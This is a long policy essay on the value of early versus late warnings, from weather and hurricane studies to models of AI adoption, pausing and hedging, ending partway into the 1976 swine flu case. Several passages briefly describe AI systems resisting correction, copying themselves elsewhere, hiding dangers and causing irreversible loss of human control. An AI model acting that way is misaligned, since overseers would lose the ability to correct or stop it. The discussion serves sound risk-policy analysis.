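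Advisories with longer lead times tend to precede heavier snow, so simply comparing them with later advisories would mislead. Anand compared days within the same county, year and month. He controlled for the actual weather on that day and the days around it, the error in the snow forecast, the type of advisory and the time of day it was issued. The remaining differences in lead time should come mostly from how storms develop and from forecasters' judgement about when to issue an advisory. If forecasters issue earlier advisories when they privately expect more crashes, the estimated benefit of longer lead times would be too low.

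Anand estimates that an extra hour of lead time reduces crashes on the day of the advisory by roughly 0.5%, with detailed estimates ranging from about 0.3% to 0.5%. An increase of one standard deviation, or 17.6 hours, reduced crashes by 5.1–7.6%. Compared with advisories issued only as the bad weather began, the actual lead times prevented about ten crashes per 100,000 people a year, which Anand values at about $150 million a year across the 11 states. The published version, *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?* (Anand, 2025), keeps the main finding and adds that the benefit of further lead time does not diminish as lead time grows. For the flood warnings in Glasgow, by contrast, lead time beyond five hours saved nothing more.

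People and institutions both used the extra time. Mobile phone data showed that each extra hour of warning reduced visits to shops, offices, schools and other places by 0.19% on the day of the advisory. In Iowa, snowplough crews worked 0.8% longer that day for each extra hour, and spread about 2% more salt and other de-icing material the day before. Fewer trips probably explain only part of the fall in crashes, because to explain all of it, a given drop in visits would have to prevent nearly ten times as many crashes as it does on days without an advisory. When lead times exceeded about 30 hours, some of the danger also moved to the day before the advisory, when crashes rose, perhaps because people went shopping early.

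Earlier advisories had larger errors in their snow forecasts but still led to fewer crashes. Lead times at the 25th and 75th percentiles reduced crashes by about 8% and 16%, while forecast errors at the same percentiles changed them by less than 4% and 5%. This seems to support early ambiguous warning, though the ambiguity here was mild. Anand measured accuracy by the amount of snow, so the forecasts were wrong about how bad the weather would be but left much less doubt about its form. A road crew needs salt and ploughs for four inches of snow as well as for eight. A warning that AI might cause serious harm within five years gives much less guidance about what to prepare.

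Anand's results don't contradict Millner and Heyen either. With daily forecast updates, an advisory 48 hours ahead is a forecast two periods ahead, well within the range where most of the precision falls in their model. Anand shows that over hours and days, lead time can matter more than accuracy, but we can't infer from the study whether a vague warning years ahead is worth having if a good one will come months ahead.

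### When more time doesn't help

Earlier warning of tornadoes has not always meant fewer deaths. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times and Tornado Casualties* (Sutter and Simmons, 2006) covers tornadoes in the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2002. Warnings reduced injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes, but at longer lead times there were more deaths than with no warning.

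The result is weak evidence that long warnings kill people, because it depends heavily on a few very deadly storms. Simmons also gave a plausible alternative explanation in Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. The largest tornadoes kill more people, and they almost always get longer warnings because they stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect. Simmons also worried that a long warning might tempt some people to flee by car, which is more dangerous than staying at home, but the study had no data on how the victims died. The two economists did not recommend giving up on longer lead times. The publisher's description of their later book, *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, gives a milder conclusion, that lead time beyond 15 minutes does not reduce casualties further.

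That conclusion makes sense if the main response is to take shelter, which takes minutes. An hour's warning would be worth more to someone who could use it to reach a reinforced room. The tornado data also suggest a problem with learning from past warnings about AI. If the largest dangers are the easiest to foresee, early warnings will be associated with bad outcomes even if they help.

### When preparation has a deadline

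Evacuating a coast before a hurricane takes much longer than sheltering from a tornado. Officials typically have to decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, when the storm's track is still very uncertain. An earlier study by Eva Regnier, *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, used a model based on historical tracks to estimate how often evacuations would prove unnecessary. In the model, officials who accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be unnecessary. In some places the figure is over 90%.

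These officials can count on sharper forecasts tomorrow, but by then it may be too late to move everyone. Planning for those forecasts helps somewhat. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) compared decision-makers who apply the cost-loss rule afresh to each forecast with others who allow for the next forecast being better. In examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, allowing for this improvement reduced expected costs by up to 8%.

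Shortening preparation time may help more. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used National Hurricane Center forecasts from the 2014–2018 seasons to measure the benefit of being able to decide later. For decisions that some regions must make 48 to 72 hours ahead, every six hours cut from the required lead time can reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10%. The earlier study estimated that cutting the lead time from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs.

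Road crews and drivers in Anand's study gain from getting a warning six hours earlier, while emergency managers in Regnier's gain from being able to wait six hours longer for a more accurate forecast. Both gains come from closing the gap between the time a response takes and the lead time of a usable warning.

### Where AI departs from the model

Millner and Heyen's model assumes that a decision-maker who pays enough can make an adjustment of any size within one period, with no minimum build time. The hurricane studies expose this assumption, which matters a great deal for AI. In *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an article from the American Economic Association, Millner advises planners to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust". The article contrasts such planners with farmers, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't switch a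 few months later.

Some responses to AI are adjustable in this sense. A company can tighten its vetting of users, watch the results and relax it again. Here the model's conclusion holds, and an expensive effort to forecast misuse five years ahead would add little to good tests of current AI models. Other responses are more like planting a crop. No amount of money can put a new law and trained inspectors in place, or rebuild the electricity grid's control system, within one period.

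Adding a build time to the model changes the result. Suppose anything ordered now takes effect k periods later. The decision-maker is then aiming at the target k periods away, and forecasts with shorter lead times arrive too late to affect the order. If the costs otherwise work in the same way, the most useful forecasts look just beyond the response time, roughly k + 1 to k + 4 periods ahead instead of one to four. For the three-year grid programme, with forecasts every quarter, that means warnings from a little over three years to four years ahead.

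Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker cannot influence the target. They say their lessons suit individuals and firms better than large bodies whose actions change the uncertainties they face. In their example of climate change, a small country adapting to a warmer climate can take the warming as given, but the world as a whole can't when it decides how much to emit. A bank defending its network against AI-assisted attacks is in the small country's position, but the company deciding whether to release the AI model and a government that could slow its development are not. An early warning also gives that company or government a chance to prevent the danger or change its form, and Millner and Heyen's model does not include the value of that chance.

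The assumption of symmetric losses is easier to reject, but the consequences of rejecting it are less clear. In the model, too much protection is exactly as bad as too little, and the best choice depends only on the expected target, not on how uncertain that target is. Losses are asymmetric even for ordinary weather. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) found that US deaths rise when forecasts are too mild but do not fall when forecasts are too extreme. For a serious AI danger, too little protection could be far worse than too much, so an uncertain decision-maker should keep a safety margin.

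This asymmetry makes accuracy more valuable in general, but it doesn't automatically favour early forecasts. If protection is quick to change, a government could hold a large safety margin now and reduce it when sharper forecasts arrive. The asymmetry strengthens the case for early warning mainly when protection also takes a long time to build, because a government that has underestimated the danger can't then catch up.

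The last assumption is that new forecasts keep arriving and that accuracy at any given lead time stays the same. Weather services come close to this because they measure the atmosphere continuously. Short-range evidence about AI depends on someone building a hard enough test and getting access to the model. AISI, for example, needed five months to build a harder range after a model had beaten an earlier one. Accuracy at a given lead time may also change. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a forecast six months ahead must cover as much change as a forecast one year ahead did before.

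However, Millner and Heyen keep lead times separate by assuming that learning about one date reveals nothing about any other. AI capabilities build on one another, so a good measurement of the present also improves forecasts of the future. The AI Futures Project's November update, for instance, was based largely on METR's estimate. Funding measurements of what AI can do now may therefore be the best way to improve both early and late warnings. Millner and Heyen give similar advice for other fields, where better observations often sharpen short-range forecasts while better long-range forecasts may need new science.

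Even a modest chance that the late forecast will fail makes the early one much more valuable. In the numerical example above, the early forecast removed 0.5 of the variance on its own and 0.03 if a sharper one followed. If there is a 20% chance that the sharper forecast never comes, the early one removes about 0.13 on average, nearly four times as much as when the later forecast is certain. The chance that the sharper forecast never comes may be small for capabilities that an institute can test in a laboratory, but it is larger for a danger that a company, a government or an AI system has reason to hide.

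## Irreversible harm and irreversible policy

A decision-maker who can correct mistakes loses little by acting on a vague warning, or by ignoring one. Either mistake does more harm when it cannot be reversed. A company cannot recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a government may be unable to repeal a rule it no longer needs. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, and their results help explain when an early ambiguous warning is a reason to hold back and when it is better to wait for a precise one.

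### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more evidence arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that a planner could develop or preserve. If development would destroy the area permanently, and the planner will later learn more about its worth, developing now gives up the chance to choose with that knowledge. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count this loss. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and named it the "irreversibility effect". Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

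Suppose a company can release an AI model now and earn 10 units, but there is a 20% chance that the release will cause a harm of 40. Releasing now is worth 2 on average (10 − 0.2 × 40). If the company waits a year, it will learn whether the model is dangerous, but the gain from releasing it will have shrunk to 7. The company will then release the model only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 5.6 on average (0.8 × 7), which is 3.6 more than releasing now.

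An early ambiguous warning can be useful here even if it is too weak to justify abandoning the release. Releasing now is better than never releasing if the probability of harm is below 25%, but it is better than waiting only if the probability is below about 9%. The company should therefore wait if a warning raises the probability from 5% to 20%.

The advantage of waiting depends on the harm being irreversible and on the year producing real evidence. If the company could withdraw the model and undo three-quarters of the harm, releasing now would be worth 8, more than waiting. If tests never raised a false alarm but missed some dangerous models, they would have to catch more than about 45% of the dangerous ones for waiting to be worthwhile. A company that delays without learning anything loses 3 units of its gain for no benefit.

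### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

Expecting to know more later can justify either more or less caution now, as Larry Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Epstein compared first decisions made before a more and a less informative signal, in Blackwell's sense. The best first choice is lower with the more informative signal if the benefit of choosing slightly more now is a concave function of what the decision-maker will later believe, and higher if it is convex. If it is neither, the effect can go either way. In simple cases like the release, the prospect of learning counts against whichever action closes off later choices, which is sometimes the precaution.

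Robert Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, described two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do lasting damage, which favours acting early. Policy also has sunk costs, such as equipment that firms install to comply and cannot resell, which favour waiting. In Pindyck's model, more uncertainty made it better to wait for stronger grounds before adopting a policy, because adoption committed society to a future path of lower emissions, while a short delay added only a little pollution. That asymmetry may not hold for AI, where a single release can do most of the lasting damage at once.

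To illustrate the second irreversibility, suppose a government can adopt a rule that costs 6 and prevents the same harm of 40. The table compares the two decisions. Values for the rule are relative to having no rule.

| Choice | Value if there is no danger (80%) | Value if there is danger (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −30 | 2.0 |
| Wait a year, release only if safe | 7 | 0 | 5.6 |
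| Adopt the rule now | −6 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Wait, adopt if needed, and still avert all the harm | 0 | 34 | 6.8 |
| Wait, adopt if needed, but avert only a fifth of the harm | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

Waiting is much better than acting early if the government can still avert all the harm once it knows the truth, because 80% of the time it avoids imposing an unnecessary rule. Waiting is much worse if the late rule averts only 20% of the harm, and the two choices are equal if it averts 40%.

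Adopting the rule now is also worth more if the rule is easier to undo. If the government could repeal an unnecessary rule after a year and recover half its cost, adopting it now would be worth 4.4. Waiting would then be as good only if a late rule averted 70% of the harm.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread, when little is known about it. Applied to the example, this means the share of harm a late rule can avert may fall below 40% while officials are still collecting evidence.

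### What is hard to undo in AI

Both kinds of irreversibility are common in AI, but some steps are much easier to reverse than others.

| | Hard to undo | Easier to undo |
|---|---|---|
| AI development and use | Publishing a model's weights; losing control of an AI system; dependence on AI in schools or infrastructure | Offering a model only through the company's own servers; limited trials |
| Policy | Entrenched laws and agencies; a ban that becomes permanent; benefits lost during a delay | Executive orders; voluntary frameworks; temporary restrictions |

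A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can keep, copy and modify the model, so its developer cannot effectively withdraw it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off access within hours, unless someone has stolen them. Loss of control is harder still to reverse, since an AI system that resists correction would also resist attempts to restore control. Ordinary dependence on AI can have a similar but milder effect. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that once schools rely on language models, removing them may be impossible, even if they turn out to harm learning.

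Kolt and colleagues compare how easily governments can change their AI rules. The European Union's AI Act will be difficult to amend as a whole, although it allows changes to some key provisions. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI lasted only until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But when a policy is easy to reverse, a government that acts early may see its successor remove the protection before the danger arrives. Kolt and colleagues also point out that the frameworks they examined do not specify what information would lead to a change. The option to revise a rule does little good if nobody uses it when the evidence changes.

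Delay does irreversible harm even if the government later lifts every restriction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that very advanced AI might prevent some of these deaths. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. Each time the agreed launch date came round, people might prefer to put it off again, because the risk would be immediate and most of the benefits distant. A tightly enforced global ban would be more likely to become permanent than a pause by one company, which would end when a competitor caught up.

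### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the release example, the company learns the truth just by waiting a year. Economists who have modelled AI disagree about whether waiting is enough to learn the truth, so they give different advice about delay.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether it will happen, but each year without it makes it less likely. If the probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen has about a 10% chance of arriving each year, ten years without one lower the probability to about 8%.

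A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

where Q_N and Q_O are output with the new and the old technology, μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ its yearly arrival rate and η the chance of being unable to switch back. The damage per unit of new output is δ, the discount rate is ρ, and the g terms are growth rates. The square bracket is the value of the old output that a stuck sector loses for ever, plus the damage it suffers beyond what it produces.

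In an invented example, new output is 1.2 and old output is 1, with μ = 0.2, λ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and δ = 1.5. The discount rate is 6%, and the old and new technologies grow by 2% and 4% a year. Switching gains 0.2 a year, but the expected loss is 0.55, so the sector should wait. If η, the chance of getting stuck, were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected loss would be 0.11 and the sector should switch now.

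Faster growth can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. If the technology grew by 5% instead of 4%, the expected loss would rise from 0.55 to 0.85, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits are far in the future. Over short periods, the technology's growing lead over the old one can outweigh these effects. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* describes the best adoption path in its abstract as "gradual and typically convex", which means slow at first and then accelerating. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too fast.

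The model includes no warning before the disaster. The only precise signal is the disaster itself, which arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers the opposite assumption, that harm becomes visible only when people use AI. Economic Policy's summary of that work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives the replacement of workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real use.

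Gans's model has two periods. A planner first chooses how widely to adopt AI, and the chance of discovering that it is harmful equals the share adopted. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 40. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If adoption is reversible and next period counts 5% less than this one, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%, because the planner can stop after finding the harm. If adoption is irreversible and the probability is 20%, the best choice is to adopt about 68% in the first period. (These figures come directly from the model's payoffs. The January 2024 manuscript's printed threshold for the reversible case has a minus sign where the payoffs imply a plus.)

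The prospect of learning therefore favours more exposure in one model and less in the other, and each model fits some dangers better. AISI's cyber ranges are a form of lab learning, since nobody has to attack a real company. Effects on employment or politics may not show up in any laboratory, so a government that delays could have the same ambiguous warning a year later. In another paper, Gans finds that liability and other measures applied after harm work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This is plausible for harms that a company can pay for, but no court could compensate for the loss of control over AI.

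*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning at once. In its model, a company can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares less about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator caps the speed of expansion at what it would choose itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap as evidence comes in.

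They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company learns privately and however strongly its interests diverge from society's in the ways the model allows. This is because the company is keener to expand than the regulator, so if it stays below the cap, it must have a good reason, such as private evidence of danger, and society gains from its restraint. A speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace with a better one later, at least if the number of technology levels is finite.

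Slowing down now preserves the option of stopping later, so a speed limit is a way to act on an early ambiguous warning without a full halt. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. They also say that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That is evidence for learning by doing, though the decision to continue may still have been unwise given the risk.

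### When delay buys protection

Time is useful because it brings information, but it can also reduce the danger if researchers use it to develop better safeguards. Gan (2026) models this effect in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and asks how much a month of delay can improve safety.

The model begins when AI has fully automated software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. A company divides its computing power between customers (45%), research to make models more capable (50%) and safety research (5%). The total doubles every six months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard, or risk rate per month, is

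hazard = [h + k × speed] × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of operating the current model, k the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down doesn't reduce the danger of the steps themselves, and it lengthens exposure to each model along the way. It helps only if the extra time adds enough to S.

Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed corresponds to 1.386. The value of a short pause, per month, is then

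value = mA − w

where m is the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard, A the cumulative hazard still ahead and w the hazard of standing still. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month of delay saves about 0.117. That would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

Later months are worth less, because the current model is more dangerous and new knowledge has less future danger to reduce. After month 15.9 the value is negative, so a pause would increase the risk. If the company moves the computing power used for capability research to safety research during the pause, the first month saves 0.255 and the value stays positive until month 16.7. Even a perfectly precise warning in month 17 would come too late for either kind of pause to help.

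This result depends on what a pause involves. In Gan's model, a pause means the company stops building stronger AI systems but keeps running the current one. If the company could also shut that system down safely, waiting would be less dangerous and a late pause might still be worthwhile. Shutting it down might not be enough if someone had already stolen the system or it had copied itself elsewhere.

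Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, roughly the time a rival might need to catch up. In the scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the combined ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even if all computing power were devoted to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

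If safety research is somewhat more productive, at least 69% as productive as assumed, the company can keep them by spending the first year entirely on safety research and then repeating the original path of development. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to develop at the original pace, and the rest can go to safety research.

At that level, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Full speed leaves a 75% risk, but that figure assumes safety research is as productive as in the scenario. With research that productive, the policy would leave a risk of only 2%, so comparing 8% with 75% understates its benefit.

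This would leave customers with no service for 30 months. They would lose everything the company could have provided in the first two years, but only 13% of the value over five years, because growing computing power makes later services worth far more. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, another version would need only 7.5 months of initial learning. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and a risk of 8% would remain. Better evidence about safety research would therefore help customers as well as regulators.

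Most of the key inputs are judgments. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the possible year of delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and says of the resulting numbers, "They are not estimates." Gan derives the productivity of safety research from a further judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40%, and treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. Gan also chose a hazard curve that puts three-quarters of the danger in roughly the last three months, which helps to make early delay seem less harmful.

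Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, at 5–10%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and everything else stayed in proportion, the first month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by only about 0.009 instead of 0.117. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing development by fixing minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models.

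The general result is more robust than the figures. Early delay is valuable if safety research works, its findings also protect later models, and waiting is safer now than it will be later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for slowing capability gains, and his argument also depends on safety research being able to use the extra time well.

### Why a later pause might buy more

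Bostrom argues that the most valuable time for a pause may be after a company has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before it fully deploys it. Until AGI is built, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it, change it and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. A month of delay soon after AGI arrives would therefore improve safety more than a month of delay years earlier.

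The costs of waiting in this argument are mainly the deaths of people whom advanced AI might have saved. Bostrom's basic model assumes an average remaining life of 40 years without AGI and 1,400 years after a successful launch, and counts only people who are already alive. For someone who wants to maximise expected years of life, the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after AGI. If the expression in the square bracket is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once.

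With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay under the formula is zero if safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year, about eight months if it reduces it by 10%, and about two and a half years if it reduces it by 50%. If the reduction is 90% a year, the best delay falls to about 15 months, because most of the work is soon done. When Bostrom assumes that safety progress speeds up after AGI arrives, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years at that point. In some scenarios it is even worth hurrying towards AGI to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

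This makes late evidence important. In a version with safety tests, the best policy is to launch if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. Early warnings cannot replace such tests because they come before the system exists. But Bostrom acknowledges that late evidence is useful only if the people in charge are still able and willing to stop.

Gan tests a similar idea in the takeoff scenario. If safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is still immediately. If half of early safety knowledge also becomes useless for later models, the best time to begin moves to month 9.2. The pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 if it begins immediately. Even under assumptions that favour waiting, better timing adds little compared with pausing at all.

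The two models differ most over how dangerous it is to hold a powerful system without fully deploying it. In Bostrom's main model, the catastrophe happens at launch, so a company can study a finished system while facing only the ordinary risks of waiting. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it runs, which makes late pauses dangerous too. If companies can keep such systems contained, there is a good case for saving most of the delay until the evidence is precise, but otherwise the pause has to begin while the warnings are still ambiguous.

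Bostrom's preference for short delays also depends on whose interests count. His paper leaves future generations for later work, although extinction would be irreversible for them too, and giving them much weight could justify far longer waits. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does not claim that the analysis supports any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, computing power and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and make progress dangerously fast when it ends.

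## Limited preparations between doing nothing and a full response

The choices so far have mostly been all or nothing, such as whether to build the protection or whether to release the model now. A decision-maker with an ambiguous warning can often take a hedging action instead, which is a limited early step that makes a later full response faster, cheaper or more effective. In the grid example, where replacing the vulnerable control software takes three years, the government could pay engineers to design and test the new software now and postpone installing it until an attack looks likely.

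A hedging action prevents little or no loss by itself, whereas a full response protects people as soon as it is complete. Unlike waiting, hedging shortens the time needed to respond later. The option value in the previous section came from avoiding an irreversible action, while hedging spends money to keep open a choice that would otherwise lapse. Some early steps, such as replacing worn-out equipment, are worth taking whatever happens. A hedging action can turn out to be a waste, so its value depends on how likely the danger is and how much the action costs.

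### Three ranges of cost

Suppose a preparation costing k units would let the government finish the three-year programme in the few months after the late signal. The programme would still cost 20 units and prevent a loss of 80, and the probability of an attack and the accuracy of both signals would stay the same. Assume also that an error in one signal doesn't change the probability of an error in the other.

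In 100 cases, as before, starting the full programme after each of the early signal's 38 alarms gains 360. The government could instead prepare after each alarm and finish the programme only if the late signal confirms the danger. The late signal would catch 13.3 (95%) of the 14 real attacks and repeat 1.2 (5%) of the 24 false alarms. The government would then prevent a loss of 1,064 and pay 290 for 14.5 programmes, a gain of 774 before the cost of the preparations. Preparing is better than starting at once if

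774 − 38k > 360, or k < 10.9

The advantage comes from avoiding 23.5 programmes, at the price of missing an extra 0.7 of an attack.

The early signal is silent in the other 62 cases, six of which end in an attack. Starting the full programme then would lose money. If the government has not prepared, it can only run the crash programme when the late signal comes, which costs 10 and prevents 20% of the loss. The late signal catches 5.7 of these attacks and gives 2.8 false alarms, so the crash programme gains 29 (5.7 × 20 − 8.5 × 10). A government that has prepared can finish the full programme instead and gain 286 (5.7 × 80 − 8.5 × 20), minus the cost of preparing 62 times. Preparing despite the early signal's silence is better if

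286 − 62k > 29, or k < 4.1

If k is below about 4.1, the government should prepare without waiting for a warning. Between about 4.1 and 10.9, it should prepare only after an early alarm and complete the programme after a late one. Above 10.9, it should skip the preparation and start the full programme after an early alarm. The table gives each plan's average value per case, including the use of the crash programme as a fallback where nothing better is ready.

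| Cost of preparation (k) | Prepare without any warning | Prepare after an early alarm | Start the full programme after an early alarm | What the early signal adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 15 | −4.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

The last column compares the best plan overall with the best plan that uses only the late signal. An early warning adds nothing if the preparation is cheap, because the government would prepare anyway. It adds most, about 3.1, when the preparation has a middling cost (k of about 9.1). For very expensive preparations it still adds 2.4, but only by prompting the full programme.

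In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) make the same point about warnings of climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. They write that if an action costs nothing and helps when tipping occurs, any warning is "superfluous" and people should just take the action.

The limits of 4.1 and 10.9 hardly depend on the signals being independent. If the signals' errors overlapped as much as possible, the limits would fall only to about 4.0 and 10.5, because the late signal makes few errors. The limits depend more on whether the programme needs the preparatory work anyway. If it does, k counts towards the later bill of 20, and the limits rise to about 4.8 and 17.6. Designing the new software is probably work of this kind, but renting a warehouse for spare parts is not.

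### Responding to weak signals

Business strategists reached a similar idea in the 1970s, after the Arab oil embargo surprised many large companies. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, pointed out that most of these companies had modern forecasting and planning systems. People had blamed earlier corporate crises on a lack of such systems. In Ansoff's view, strategic information reached managers too late for a good response, and the planning cycle was too slow for fast-moving events.

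The proposed remedy was to match the response to the quality of the information. *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"* (Arnold, 1981) describes a version that Ansoff published in 1976. It distinguishes five levels of knowledge. At the lowest, managers have only a vague sense that some threat is developing. They then learn its source, its concrete form, the possible responses and finally the consequences. Ansoff offers three types of response: watching more closely, becoming more flexible and acting directly. Each can concern the firm itself or its surroundings. Ansoff asked which decisions the available information could already support, instead of starting with a decision and looking for the information it required, as conventional planning did.

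Arnold doubts that this works in practice. People may recognise weak signals only in hindsight, in which case the early-warning system gives only late warnings. Managers would also need to know how long after the signal the event will come, and Ansoff does not explain how they could. He also does not examine the cost of flexibility, which is k in the grid example. Arnold adds that a permanent sense of crisis eventually feels normal, so attention fades. These objections are fair, but they apply more to relying on managers' alertness than to preparing for a danger that someone has already identified.

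Weather services have made graded responses more exact. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) sets out rules that turn the probability and severity of a hazard into a warning level. The level can rise as the hazard approaches, even if its probability and severity stay the same. This suits households that need a few hours to respond, but an organisation that needs months should start work when it receives the distant warning. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore expect users with different response times to need a "dashboard" of warnings instead of a single one.

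### Releasing money in stages

Humanitarian organisations have made staged preparation routine. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC 2022) describes forecast-based financing, in which a national society agrees in advance on a forecast threshold and the actions that should follow. The money arrives automatically when the forecast crosses the threshold. This removes most of the decision time, which took up about half of the 30 days' warning in the NATO study.

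Ethiopia's protocol for drought has two thresholds. In September 2024, seasonal forecasts of drought met the first, which released 207,308 Swiss francs to support 70,000 people, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Ethiopian Red Cross Society acts to anticipate the impacts of drought* (2024). The second threshold depends on expected crop yields. Climate Centre's *Ethiopian Red Cross triggers last part of two-stage Early Action Protocol* (2025) reports that forecasts did not reach it at first, so the Red Cross paused the work. In late October 2025, two districts crossed the threshold, which released just over 140,000 more francs to help 35,000 people with livestock vaccinations, cash for animal feed, water and sanitation, and paid work.

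The pause shows that an organisation can stop between stages and restart a year later. But the first stage was more than a hedge, because it paid for similar help that was useful in itself. The sums were also small, and neither report measures how much suffering the scheme prevented.

Devex's *Could we deliver aid before a disaster strikes* cites a study in which preparation sped up relief by more than a week and saved more than two dollars of later aid for each dollar spent. It also gives an estimate by Maarten van Aalst of the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre that the best forecasts of major events are right about half the time. If preparation saves money only when the disaster comes, acting on such a forecast saves little more than it costs on average, not counting the suffering it prevents.

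Some preparations are cheap enough to be worth making without a forecast. Red Cross protocols can pay for annual readiness and for stockpiling supplies, while holding back the money for early action until the forecast crosses the threshold. IFRC reviewed its simplified protocols and found that funding for readiness and stockpiling fills a gap in anticipatory aid. This funding corresponds to the lowest of the three cost ranges.

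### The swine flu programme of 1976

Separating a preparation from the full response is harder when lives seem to depend on speed. In early 1976, laboratories identified a swine flu virus in recruits at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a 1978 study for the US health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg count one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 recruits who had apparently caught the virus and resisted it. Nobody found it spreading between people anywhere else.

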